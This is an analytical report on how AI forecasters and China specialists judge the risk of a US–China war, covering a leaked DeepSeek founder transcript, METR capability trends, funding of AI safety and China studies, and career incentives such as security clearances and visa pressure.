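There were reasons to doubt that the transcript was genuine. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, describes a 42-page PDF that speech-recognition software had produced and AI had tidied up, without marking who was speaking, and found no recording of the meeting online. But 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*, obtained the transcript, and an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told them it was genuine.

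Other reporting supports the leaked remarks. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended a funding round days after the remarks spread. A month before the leak, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang had repeatedly told investors in May that he was pursuing AGI. The main message of the remarks is therefore safe to rely on, though transcription software may have gotten individual figures wrong.

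In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek works only on the main path to AGI and that its consumer and business products are by-products. He won't work on video generation, for example, because he thinks it has little to do with intelligence. He says last year's step toward AGI was models that reason before they answer, and this year's is agents, which carry out tasks. Next he expects models that keep learning after their initial training. A singularity would follow, when a model can do everything people can do and develops its own successor, and AI would move into robots only after that. Liang calls this sequence a conjecture, but he heads a leading Chinese lab and is putting recursive self-improvement ahead of the robots that Wang thought Chinese companies preferred.

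An analyst who assumed that no Chinese lab was aiming for AGI has to drop that assumption, but needn't raise their estimate of the risk of war by much. A lab can want AGI without wanting a decisive strategic advantage. Liang says he would release even his strongest model, and that history would cast aside a company that tried to keep the gains from AI to itself. The remarks may matter more for what Americans fear, since an official who thought China wasn't trying to build AGI might react badly to learning otherwise. *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, adds that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour conversation.

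The transcript is much weaker evidence about what Xi and the rest of the Party leadership believe. Liang had been talking about AGI in public for years, and he would presumably have told investors the same thing whether or not Xi agreed with him. Money or chips from the state would be better evidence. Liang told investors the government wouldn't give DeepSeek a cent if it failed, though ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally. He also said Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies.

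If China's leaders had been convinced that AGI would decide the balance of power, they might have sent more of those chips to the lab most committed to building it. This is only weak evidence of what they believed, because Huawei may have been making an ordinary commercial decision, and Liang said the bigger companies needed the chips more than DeepSeek did.

### Three years after a warning about hype

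In September 2023, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, in which O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that policymakers were taking speculative claims about superintelligence too seriously. The commentary put the sceptical case to foreign-policy readers, and a China specialist could reasonably have relied on it. But it doesn't show what China specialists without AI knowledge get wrong, because O'Shaughnessy had a technical background in machine learning and was not a China specialist.

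O'Shaughnessy mainly argued that the excitement came from extending a recent trend, in which more data and computing power had produced better models. Many trends in machine learning had been short-lived. Developers might run out of good text to train on or struggle to sustain the rising costs, and their models still gave unreliable answers to simple prompts. O'Shaughnessy also wrote that the Biden administration had so far balanced the benefits of chip restrictions against the risk of inflaming great-power conflict, and warned that a belief in imminent superintelligence could push officials toward more extreme measures.

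The trend has continued for three years since then. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

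The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the exact numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress may therefore be speeding up or slowing down even if the horizon doubles at a steady rate.

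Real work is also messier than METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

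On the other hand, AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR report on Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. A shortage of computing power could still slow it down.

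O'Shaughnessy thought further incremental improvement was almost certain. But a China specialist who left AI out of a ten-year forecast because of the commentary no longer has a good reason to do so. Whether superintelligence will follow is still uncertain. The commentary's warning about chip controls may be more relevant now, since officials have better evidence for rapid progress and could still overreact to it.

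AI analysts have underestimated progress too. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra, by then at METR, called the prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, but it comes from harder tasks, so it doesn't settle whether that prediction was too conservative.

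Faster AI progress affects only part of a war-risk estimate. The AI analyst and the China specialist in the earlier example multiplied a 20 percent chance of a long American lead by a 10 percent chance of a Chinese attack and got 2 percent. If METR's figures persuade the AI analyst to double the chance of a long lead, the result rises to 4 percent. If the China specialist instead triples the chance of an attack, the result rises to 6 percent, but METR's figures have no bearing on that judgment.

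### How far ahead America is

METR's tests don't show how far behind Chinese labs are, and people who follow Chinese AI closely disagree. Graylin put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months. Liang told investors that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind, with a twentieth of the computing power, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a Chinese summary of the transcript.

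They may be measuring different things. Liang thought Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones for users within the year, which is compatible with a short gap on ordinary tasks. But he said the largest American models were about ten times the size of the largest Chinese ones, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train anything that big. He was also asking investors for money, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage of computing power.

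The difference matters a great deal if recursive self-improvement happens. If AI sped up research fivefold in both countries, a three-month lead would amount to 15 months of progress at the old pace, and an 18-month lead to seven and a half years. Beijing would therefore have much more to fear if Liang's figure were right than if Graylin's were, provided Chinese leaders believed the argument.

Even then, a long lead might not be decisive. Wang, like Graylin, points out that America couldn't keep the atomic bomb to itself. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* replies that being first with the bomb did matter in the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much coming second, or even fourth, mattered in the Cold War. On that view, the danger of an American lead depends partly on whether Washington and Beijing are in a struggle for survival or a long contest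 for advantage, and AI analysts can't learn that by studying the models.

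## Who funds each field and who talks to whom

Money for frontier AI analysis comes mainly from people who made fortunes in technology, and it is growing very fast. China studies depends on universities, the federal government and a few old foundations, and federal funding has become unreliable since 2025. The two fields also hire and meet through different institutions, although they overlap at a few places in Washington.

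### What AI funders spend

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the biggest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (such as training people and starting organisations). Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

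Most of this funding probably has nothing to do with China or war. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to align AI with human intentions. The grant to Epoch AI is a better comparison with China studies, because Epoch publishes data on AI progress and so employs frontier AI analysts as defined here. It received $68 million for three years, or about $23 million a year.

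Smaller philanthropies share Coefficient's worries about AI. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million to AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million.

AI companies pay their own policy staff and also spend on elections. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI politics publication Transformer, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that has raised over $100 million. It backs candidates who favour the industry and opposes policies that it thinks would help China take the lead in AI. Meta has started two funds. These funds pay for campaigning rather than research, but the campaigning reaches the same lawmakers as the research.

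### What happened to money for China studies

Title VI, which dates from 1958, is the main federal programme for foreign languages and area studies at American universities. Fulbright-Hays pays for related study abroad. The Wilson Center is a Washington think tank that Congress chartered in 1968. The federal figures in the table come from the National Humanities Alliance's *Federal Funding for the Humanities* (2026). They show what Congress approved for each fiscal year, except the 2027 figures, which are the administration's request.

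| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected | – |
| Title VI, all world regions | 75.4 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 0 |
| Fulbright-Hays, all world regions | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Wilson Center, all subjects | 15 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The 2025 figure for Title VI is misleading because universities lost the grants the money was meant to continue. The U.S. Department of Education ended the grants that September and redirected the money, saying the programmes were "inconsistent with Administration priorities". Magdó (2026), in *Title VI Today and the Future(s) of SEEES*, counts 228 cancelled grants and over $30 million in lost fellowships for about 1,900 students. Magdó sits on the board of a council of grantees, so isn't neutral, but no one seems to dispute the cancellations.

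Congress restored the funding in January 2026 with votes from both parties. In June the government announced a new competition to replace the usual one for Title VI and another to replace Fulbright-Hays, according to NAICU's *ED and State Departments to Award $80 Million in International Education Grants*. The larger one, described in the U.S. Department of Education's *Centers Aligned with Areas for National Need (CAANN) Program* (2026), offers $70 million in about 50 awards averaging $1.4 million and lasting up to four years. One year's money apparently has to pay for four years of work, at about $17.5 million a year. Total funding could recover if Congress keeps approving money and the department uses it for new awards. The long awards would at least protect the winners if Congress agreed to the request for zero funding in 2027.

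The rules list 18 languages, including Mandarin. Applicants can also earn up to 10 of 145 points for bringing AI tools into classrooms, but a student of Chinese politics won't learn much about how labs train models from a tutoring program.

None of these figures shows China's share. As a rough guide, Magdó reports that centres for Russian, East European and Eurasian studies expected about $4 million a year in fellowships and lost a further $3.3 million in cancelled grants. Even if China studies received twice the combined amount, which is only a guess, that would be about $15 million, less than Epoch AI now gets from Coefficient in a year.

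The Wilson Center also shrank in April 2025. After an executive order limited it to what the law required, it put about 130 staff on leave and kept five, according to Reuters' *Trump administration shutters DC foreign policy think tank Wilson Center* (2025). A Wilson Center staff list from around that time includes the directors of the Kissinger Institute on China and the United States and the China Environment Forum. In *USIP, the Wilson Center, and the Politics of Wrecking* (2025), the political scientist Paul Staniland regrets the loss of institutions between government and universities. He argues that they could support longer projects than government usually can, and that the public could use their work more easily than most academic research.

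The Wilson Center has since recovered a little. In May 2026 it named 11 research fellows from more than 600 applicants (Wilson Center, 2026). Four of their projects concern China, and one of these, Sunny Cheung's, covers China's future industries and what they mean for American and Taiwanese technology strategy.

Americans who want to study in China itself have lost more options. USCET lists the Critical Language Scholarship, the National Security Language Initiative for Youth, the Boren and Fulbright fellowships and the Peace Corps among the programmes that closed during the pandemic and have not reopened, at least in mainland China. Chinese government money is available, but many students are reluctant to take it.

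Older foundations such as the Henry Luce Foundation and the Ford Foundation have supported American scholarship on China for decades. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funds NBR's *Chinese Language Fellowship Program, 2026-2027*, which sends American graduate students to Taiwan for a year of full-time Chinese study. Universities probably matter more than any of these foundations, since they pay most professors' salaries. China studies may therefore still be the larger field, even though AI analysis is attracting far more new money.

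The cost of rebuilding China expertise looks small beside that new money. China-US Focus' *America's China Expertise Gap as a Strategic Vulnerability* (2026) proposes fellowships for 1,000 people a year, at $150–200 million, and doubling Title VI to about $150 million. The whole package would cost $300–350 million a year, roughly what Coefficient committed to AI in August. (The proposal appeared on a website that a Hong Kong foundation runs to promote better US–China relations.)

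### Who talks to whom

A good map of the two networks would be based on counts of co-authored papers, shared conferences and citations. Grant records, job advertisements and membership lists give a rougher picture.

Much of the AI network runs through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people fear an AI catastrophe. Coefficient Giving advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum for more than ten grantmakers and other senior staff. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects appeared on the movement's opportunities board. Anyone in the world could apply, but a historian of the Chinese Communist Party was unlikely to see it.

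China specialists have a close circle too. Of the eight people in USCET's working group, one is a former president of the National Committee on United States-China Relations, another spent four years on its staff, and a third sits on its board. The group consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals, including a dozen American universities, Peking University, the FBI and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department. It also consulted the Ford Foundation and companies such as 3M, Mars and Visa, but no AI developer and none of the AI funders described above. This is weak evidence that China specialists are isolated from the AI field, because the group was studying exchanges in the social sciences and humanities and had no particular reason to consult AI developers.

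The fields do meet at two institutions on the list: RAND, a large think tank that advises the government, and Georgetown University, home of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Both have received AI money from Open Philanthropy. The fields also meet at Brookings, which employs Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, and has hosted AI fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in government and think tanks, does more to connect AI with Congress than with China studies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that most of Horizon's early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology.

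The divide is therefore only partly one between San Francisco and Washington, and it is becoming less so. Coefficient, for example, recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. The two fields probably differ more in their contacts in Beijing. Most of USCET's working group went there in December 2025 to meet officials and scholars. AI researchers have some channels too, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from many countries. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 in grants for these dialogues in 2025 and 2026, so at least one older foundation now funds contact between AI scientists. Such contacts matter because outsiders can't tell from a field's papers alone which ones its specialists take seriously, as Collins and Evans pointed out.

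### Whether AI funders shape conclusions

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through Horizon, which it had effectively created the year before. The three senators working most closely with Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND $15.5 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend as its chief executive, Jason Matheny, saw fit. That September, Matheny joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

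Critics told Politico that the money was drawing attention away from the harms that AI already causes. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would push Congress to require licences for advanced AI, which would protect established companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

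Those named disagreed. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the organization funds many people who don't share its concerns about catastrophe, and that strict rules would burden rich companies most because they build the most dangerous systems. Moskovitz, who had also invested in Anthropic, promised to give any returns to charity. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship doesn't pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs. RAND said it has strict rules against funders influencing its findings, and CSET said it chooses its own projects and recommendations. The Center for a New American Security, another grantee, said it takes no institutional positions on policy.

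The reply about screening is only partly convincing. Politico found an August 2022 document that said the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the fellowship valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for *Fortune*, went too far in calling the influence covert, since Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. The better complaint, which a former congressman made to Politico, is that fellows should disclose the original source of the money.

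Chip policy connects the network's influence to the risk of war with China, although Politico's critics were not worried about war. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* notes that effective altruists and national security hawks both tend to support export controls as a way to limit China's military use of AI. If the controls make Beijing fear that it is falling behind for good, the network's influence could affect the risk of war as well as estimates of it.

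A funder can affect those estimates without pressuring anyone. Suppose half of all qualified analysts think AGI is near, and a funder that agrees hires ten of them. They soon publish ten new reports saying AGI is near, although nobody has changed their mind and there is no new evidence. Politico's reporting fits this kind of selection better than it fits funders telling researchers what to conclude. Because of this selection, ten grantees of one foundation who agree about AGI should persuade a reader less than ten analysts who agree but have separate sources of income.

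AI companies have a more direct financial interest in what Washington believes about China. Transformer, citing *The New Yorker*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 submission on the government's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its argument for looser copyright rules. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a congressional subcommittee that China was outspending America on AI. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

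Transformer accepts that some of these people sincerely believe what they say. It quotes the companies' conflicting public positions but includes no response from them to the charge that they use the race for profit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter chip controls because he thinks China could overtake America militarily if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each argument suits the company making it, so commercial interest can't be used to judge which is right.

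These companies need China to look like a strong rival, but they don't need war to look likely. But talk of a race may raise the risk of war by changing what people in Beijing believe. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it much harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

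Transformer's article is also evidence against the idea that funders dictate conclusions. It attacks the belief in a race to AGI, and it says that organisations funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), including RAND and CSET, helped spread that belief in Washington. Yet the article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. A critic could reply that the article still treats advanced AI as very dangerous, which is the belief Coefficient cares about most.

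### Government and defence money

The clearest pressure that government funding puts on China specialists is political. Magdó says that the Department of Education gave no evidence in 2025 that any individual grantee had performed badly. The department's 2026 rules let it pass over a higher-ranked application if the proposed work conflicts with the administration's priorities. A centre that depends on these grants has good reason to avoid annoying the administration, but the rules don't reward a high or low estimate of the risk of war.

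Defence money could affect such estimates more directly, because a think tank that studies the Chinese military for the Pentagon may get more work if that military looks threatening. Transformer mentions a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that compared competition over AI to the space race. The Center later polled China experts about Taiwan, but this does not show that a contractor changed anyone's view of Taiwan.

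Other funding probably has the opposite effect. American universities with campuses in China, and organisations that run exchanges, need decent relations with Beijing and may prefer to sound calm. Researchers could look for both effects by asking China specialists who funds their work and how likely they think war is, then comparing the estimates by funder. They could ask AI analysts the same questions. A difference wouldn't prove that money had changed anyone's mind, since people who already fear war may seek out defence work. Asking the same people before and after they won a grant would be more informative.

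## What each career rewards and punishes

Few people learn both AI and China, because learning a second field takes years and often brings little reward. These deterrents don't make anyone's judgement worse, but other incentives can bias people who already work in one field, such as a China scholar who needs a visa or an AI forecaster who wants to be first with a prediction. Training more people in both subjects wouldn't remove that bias.

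### Years of study and lost pay

The U.S. Department of State gives diplomats 88 weeks, or 2,200 class hours, to learn Mandarin, and pays them a salary while they study. Spanish or French takes 24 to 30 weeks, according to the National Academies. A university student with five hours of Chinese class a week, 30 weeks a year, would need almost 15 years to complete 2,200 hours. Most people who learn Chinese to a professional level therefore need an intensive programme or a long stay somewhere Chinese is spoken.

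There is no official figure for how long it takes to learn AI. A reasonable guess is one or two years of full-time study for someone who already programs and knows some statistics, and three or four for someone who doesn't. That should be enough to follow researchers' arguments, though not to train a frontier model. Learning how Chinese politics and security policy work might take another three or four years, mostly on the job. Someone starting from nothing would need perhaps six to ten years to become an expert in both fields.

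Technical staff at the leading labs commonly earn several times as much as an assistant professor or a junior think-tank analyst. Suppose an AI researcher earns $400,000 a year and a China analyst at a think tank earns $90,000. The researcher would lose about $680,000 in pay by taking 88 weeks off to study Chinese, while the analyst would lose about $150,000 by taking the same time off to study machine learning.

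A China specialist who retrains in AI could expect to earn back the cost, because employers pay well for AI skills. But most of the best-paid AI jobs have nothing to do with China, so some specialists who retrain will probably leave the subject. AI researchers have less financial reason to learn about China, since a lab is unlikely to pay them much more for being able to read Party documents.

### Security clearances

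Many American students believe that time in China will keep them from a government career. USCET's Rosie Levine told The PIE News there is no "clear evidence" that time there hurts an applicant's chances of getting a security clearance, but that many students avoid programmes in China anyway. According to 80,000 Hours, Helen Toner, then director of strategy at CSET, suggested that long stays in China, or close and ongoing contact with Chinese nationals, could make a clearance harder to get. Both could be right, because an applicant may face more questions and a longer wait and still get a clearance.

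Officials judge applicants for security clearances by 13 criteria. Under Guideline B, which covers foreign influence, they consider whether relatives, friends or business associates abroad could create a conflict of interest or leave the applicant open to pressure, according to Tully Legal's *The Hazards of Being a Global Citizen and Doing Classified Work*. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, says the guideline also affects anyone who keeps up "close and continuing contact" with foreigners. The guideline is therefore mainly about relationships, so a semester in Beijing isn't a problem in itself. But a student who stays for two years and learns good Chinese will almost certainly make friends there.

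The government has some reason to ask. USCET acknowledges that Chinese intelligence agents have approached American students in China and recruited a few. ClearanceJobs cites a 2008 government study that found that 58 percent of people who had spied against the United States since 1990 had relatives or close friends overseas. That figure doesn't measure how risky such applicants are, because many people have friends overseas and very few of them spy.

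The best public data on clearance denials are from 2019. Bloomberg's *Mistrust and the Hunt for Spies Among Chinese Americans* analysed more than 26,000 clearance decisions on federal contractors. Between 2000 and 2009, the Pentagon denied 44 percent of applicants with ties to China, the same rate as for those with ties to other countries. From 2010 to October 2019, the rate for China rose to 61 percent. The rate for all other countries fell to 34 percent, according to the South China Morning Post's *Suspected of spying for just being Chinese*, which carried the same analysis.

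Students can't work out their own chances from these figures. Bloomberg counted ties such as family and financial relationships, which are much stronger than a year at a Chinese university. Denial rates this high also suggest that most of the decisions concerned people the Pentagon had already flagged. If 1,000 applicants had studied in China, investigators formally objected to 50, and judges turned down 61 percent of those, about 30 people would be refused, or 3 percent of all applicants.

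Delays may put off more people than denials. One applicant applied for a clearance in January 2015 and didn't receive the government's formal statement of its concerns until December 2016. Murphy, a Defense Department administrative judge, later denied the clearance because of the applicant's family connections to China. In another foreign-influence case (Cefola, 2026), which may not have involved China, the applicant waited 23 months for the statement and another nine for the denial. Contested cases like these probably take longer than most, but few graduates can wait even a year for a first job. *America must invest in expertise and skills to compete with China* (2019), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, said that slow investigations of people with international experience were discouraging applicants.

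Students with no relatives in China therefore probably overestimate their chance of being refused, but they are right to expect a wait. The government could settle this by publishing approval rates and waiting times for applicants who studied in mainland China and for those who studied in Taiwan.

Chinese-born AI researchers have better reason to worry, since many have family in China. They could also acquire dual expertise fastest, so the clearance system probably shuts out some of the best candidates. Americans who want to learn about Chinese AI by working at a Chinese company face a similar problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a job at Z.ai, Huawei or SenseTime, all of which are under US trade restrictions, could make it harder to get a clearance later. It expects people who worked in China for foreign media to have less trouble. Time abroad can also limit careers in China, where more than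 six months of foreign study may disqualify someone from certain police jobs.

### Promotion in the Air Force

People who do get into government may find that knowing about China doesn't help them get promoted. In *Building the Knowledge and Skills the U.S. Air Force Needs*, RAND studied one employer that says it wants this knowledge. RAND researcher Miriam Matthews discussed the findings in a 2026 Federal News Network interview, *Having expertise doesn't always mean the system knows what to do*.

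Matthews said that during the Cold War and the post-9/11 wars, officers often saw regional expertise as a career risk. It took them away from the assignments that promotion systems reward, so a pilot might have to choose between becoming an excellent pilot and an excellent regional specialist. The researchers heard similar worries from airmen today. The Air Force also has no single way to identify its China experts, so someone can spend years learning Chinese and then get a post that doesn't use it. Matthews said airmen found this very discouraging, and that employers outside the Air Force want their skills.

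The Air Force did some things better in the Cold War. Cristina Garafola, also of RAND, said it built knowledge of Soviet operations into its doctrine and rotated units through Europe, where veterans with years or decades of experience trained them. Ordinary units learned about the Soviet military this way even though promotion boards didn't reward regional experience then either. An AI lab or policy institute could perhaps do something similar with China by teaching all its analysts the basics and keeping a few specialists to correct them.

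RAND's interviews show what airmen believe about promotion, but testing those beliefs would require comparing promotion rates for similar officers with and without China training. The careers of the Air Force's top generals are at least consistent with the airmen's account. *Rising Stars over the Pacific?* (Mahnken and Mahnken, 2026) found that all but two Air Force chiefs of staff since 1982 had been fighter pilots, although combat pilots make up less than a fifth of the service.

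The Navy, by contrast, has traditionally treated tours in the Pacific as a step toward its top jobs, so regional experience doesn't have to hurt a career. But an admiral can command ships in the Pacific for years without learning to read Chinese or understand how the Party makes decisions.

### Visas, exit bans and sanctions

China specialists depend on access to China, but its government can refuse them a visa, stop them from leaving with an exit ban, or sanction their employer. USCET says a small number of well-known exit bans and visa denials have alarmed American researchers and their universities, though incidents affecting Americans remain "extremely rare".

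In March 2021, Beijing sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Germany, which 80,000 Hours describes as Europe's leading think tank on China. It also sanctioned European and British politicians and academics, in response to Western sanctions on Chinese officials. Those sanctioned were barred from travelling to China or doing business with it. By sanctioning a whole institute, Beijing penalised analysts for their colleagues' work as well as their own. A young researcher who needs to do fieldwork in China might therefore avoid an outspoken employer, even if their own writing is careful.

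The political scientists Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed 562 China scholars outside the mainland in 2018. Truex's *Researching China in Hard Times* reports that about 9 percent said the authorities had "invited them to tea", a euphemism for questioning, in the previous ten years. About 5 percent had difficulty getting a visa, and 26 percent of those who used archives had problems with access. Twelve respondents believed Beijing had banned them from the mainland. Their subjects included Taiwan and elite politics, which matter a great deal for estimating the risk of war.

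The survey also found signs of caution. At some point in their careers, 24 percent of the scholars had steered a project away from its most sensitive aspects, and 15.5 percent had abandoned a project altogether. About 70 percent agreed that self-censorship was a problem in their field. But only 20 percent called political pressure from China a very important influence on their research, while 41 percent said this of the demands of tenure and promotion.

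Truex thinks these results may no longer hold, because the pandemic stopped most travel and China has since tightened its rules on data. A more recent survey comes from Japan, where the press reported several cases between 2013 and 2024 of China scholars detained or missing on visits to China. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 362 China scholars there in March 2025. About 27 percent had met obstacles in their research, with more among social scientists than among scholars of literature and philosophy. Some 43 percent considered political sensitivity when advising graduate students on their topics. That could leave fewer young specialists in military and elite politics, even if no scholars change their conclusions.

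Caution could still bias what the public hears. The scholars in the 2018 survey agreed that nobody should alter research findings to please Beijing, but disagreed about whether staying quiet in op-eds and talks was acceptable. Specialists usually give their views on the risk of war in op-eds, talks and testimony. If those who most fear an attack are also the most careful about saying so, these public statements will make war look less likely than China specialists think it is.

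Washington exerts pressure in the other direction. Truex says American policy circles increasingly treat ties to China as a liability, and questions whether the government wants expertise or only confirmation of what it already assumes. Truex adds that some self-described China experts who have never been there and don't speak Mandarin treat their ignorance as proof that Beijing hasn't influenced them. A specialist who wants a hearing in Washington may therefore have a reason to make China sound more threatening. It is hard to tell which pressure is stronger, and it probably varies with whether a person's next job depends more on a Chinese visa or an American official.

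### What earns standing

Frontier AI analysts gain standing by publishing quickly and giving numerical estimates. By early March 2026, for example, Cotra had publicly said that a forecast from that January was too low. Academic China specialists advance through fieldwork and peer review, which take much longer. Greitens and Truex finished their survey in June 2018 and published it in a journal in 2020. At the doubling time METR reported in November 2026, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years, so a journal article about the latest models would be badly out of date by the time it appeared.

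Peer reviewers also favour claims that an author can document, and nobody can do fieldwork on a war over an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so a junior scholar who wants tenure has little reason to write about one. Junior scholars also have less time to spare because research in China has become harder. Truex says a dissertation that would once have drawn on a hundred interviews with officials may now have to rely on a couple of dozen. Top journals haven't lowered their standards to match, so studying China at all puts young scholars at a professional disadvantage. Truex wants editors and hiring committees to take these obstacles into account.

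These habits probably lead many China specialists to leave AI out of their published work on war, whatever they think of it in private. AI analysts are more tempted to make the opposite mistake, because striking early predictions get them attention. A good record of predicting AI progress may also lead people to trust an analyst's estimate of war risk, although the two require different knowledge.

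Scoring forecasts against events should correct this, but it works badly for wars. If one forecaster puts the risk of a US–China war at 1 percent a year and another at 3 percent, the first gives five years of peace a 95 percent chance and the second gives it 86 percent. Five peaceful years would therefore hardly show who was right. AI analysts can test their understanding of China sooner by forecasting questions that will be settled within a year, such as whether Beijing will hold another large exercise around Taiwan or whom Xi will purge next. Those who do badly would learn that they need to study China or work with someone who has.

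## Research organisations that combine the two

An organisation can combine knowledge of AI and China by hiring people who have both, putting specialists in each subject on one team, or holding meetings with outside specialists. Few people have both kinds of knowledge, so most organisations rely on mixed teams and meetings. As the example of the two forecasters showed, a mixed team only helps if its members question each other's work.

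The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), probably the largest organisation that studies AI and China together, uses all three approaches. Smaller groups have read Chinese job adverts, tracked China's AI safety institute and negotiated a bilingual glossary. None of them seems to publish a war-risk estimate.

### How CSET began

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start CSET under Jason Matheny. Matheny had run IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the funder thought national-security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which doesn't prevent accidents or arms races. Its case for CSET also cited possible dangers from advanced AI, including a war started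 by a "use it or lose it" first strike.

The founding team was strong on China and security. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source branch, and had taught Chinese at Georgetown. Helen Toner had advised Open Philanthropy on AI policy and then lived in Beijing to study the Chinese AI industry. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on strategic stability between the United States, Russia and China at the Pentagon. Dewey Murdick, who ran data science, knew machine learning. But none of the seven colleagues profiled alongside Matheny came from a company building frontier models. This gap was smaller in 2019, when labs published more of their work, than it would be now.

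Open Philanthropy also noted the risks that the grant might be premature and that drawing attention to AI and security might lead to hasty regulation. It wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in 2021, but Open Philanthropy still gave CSET more money.

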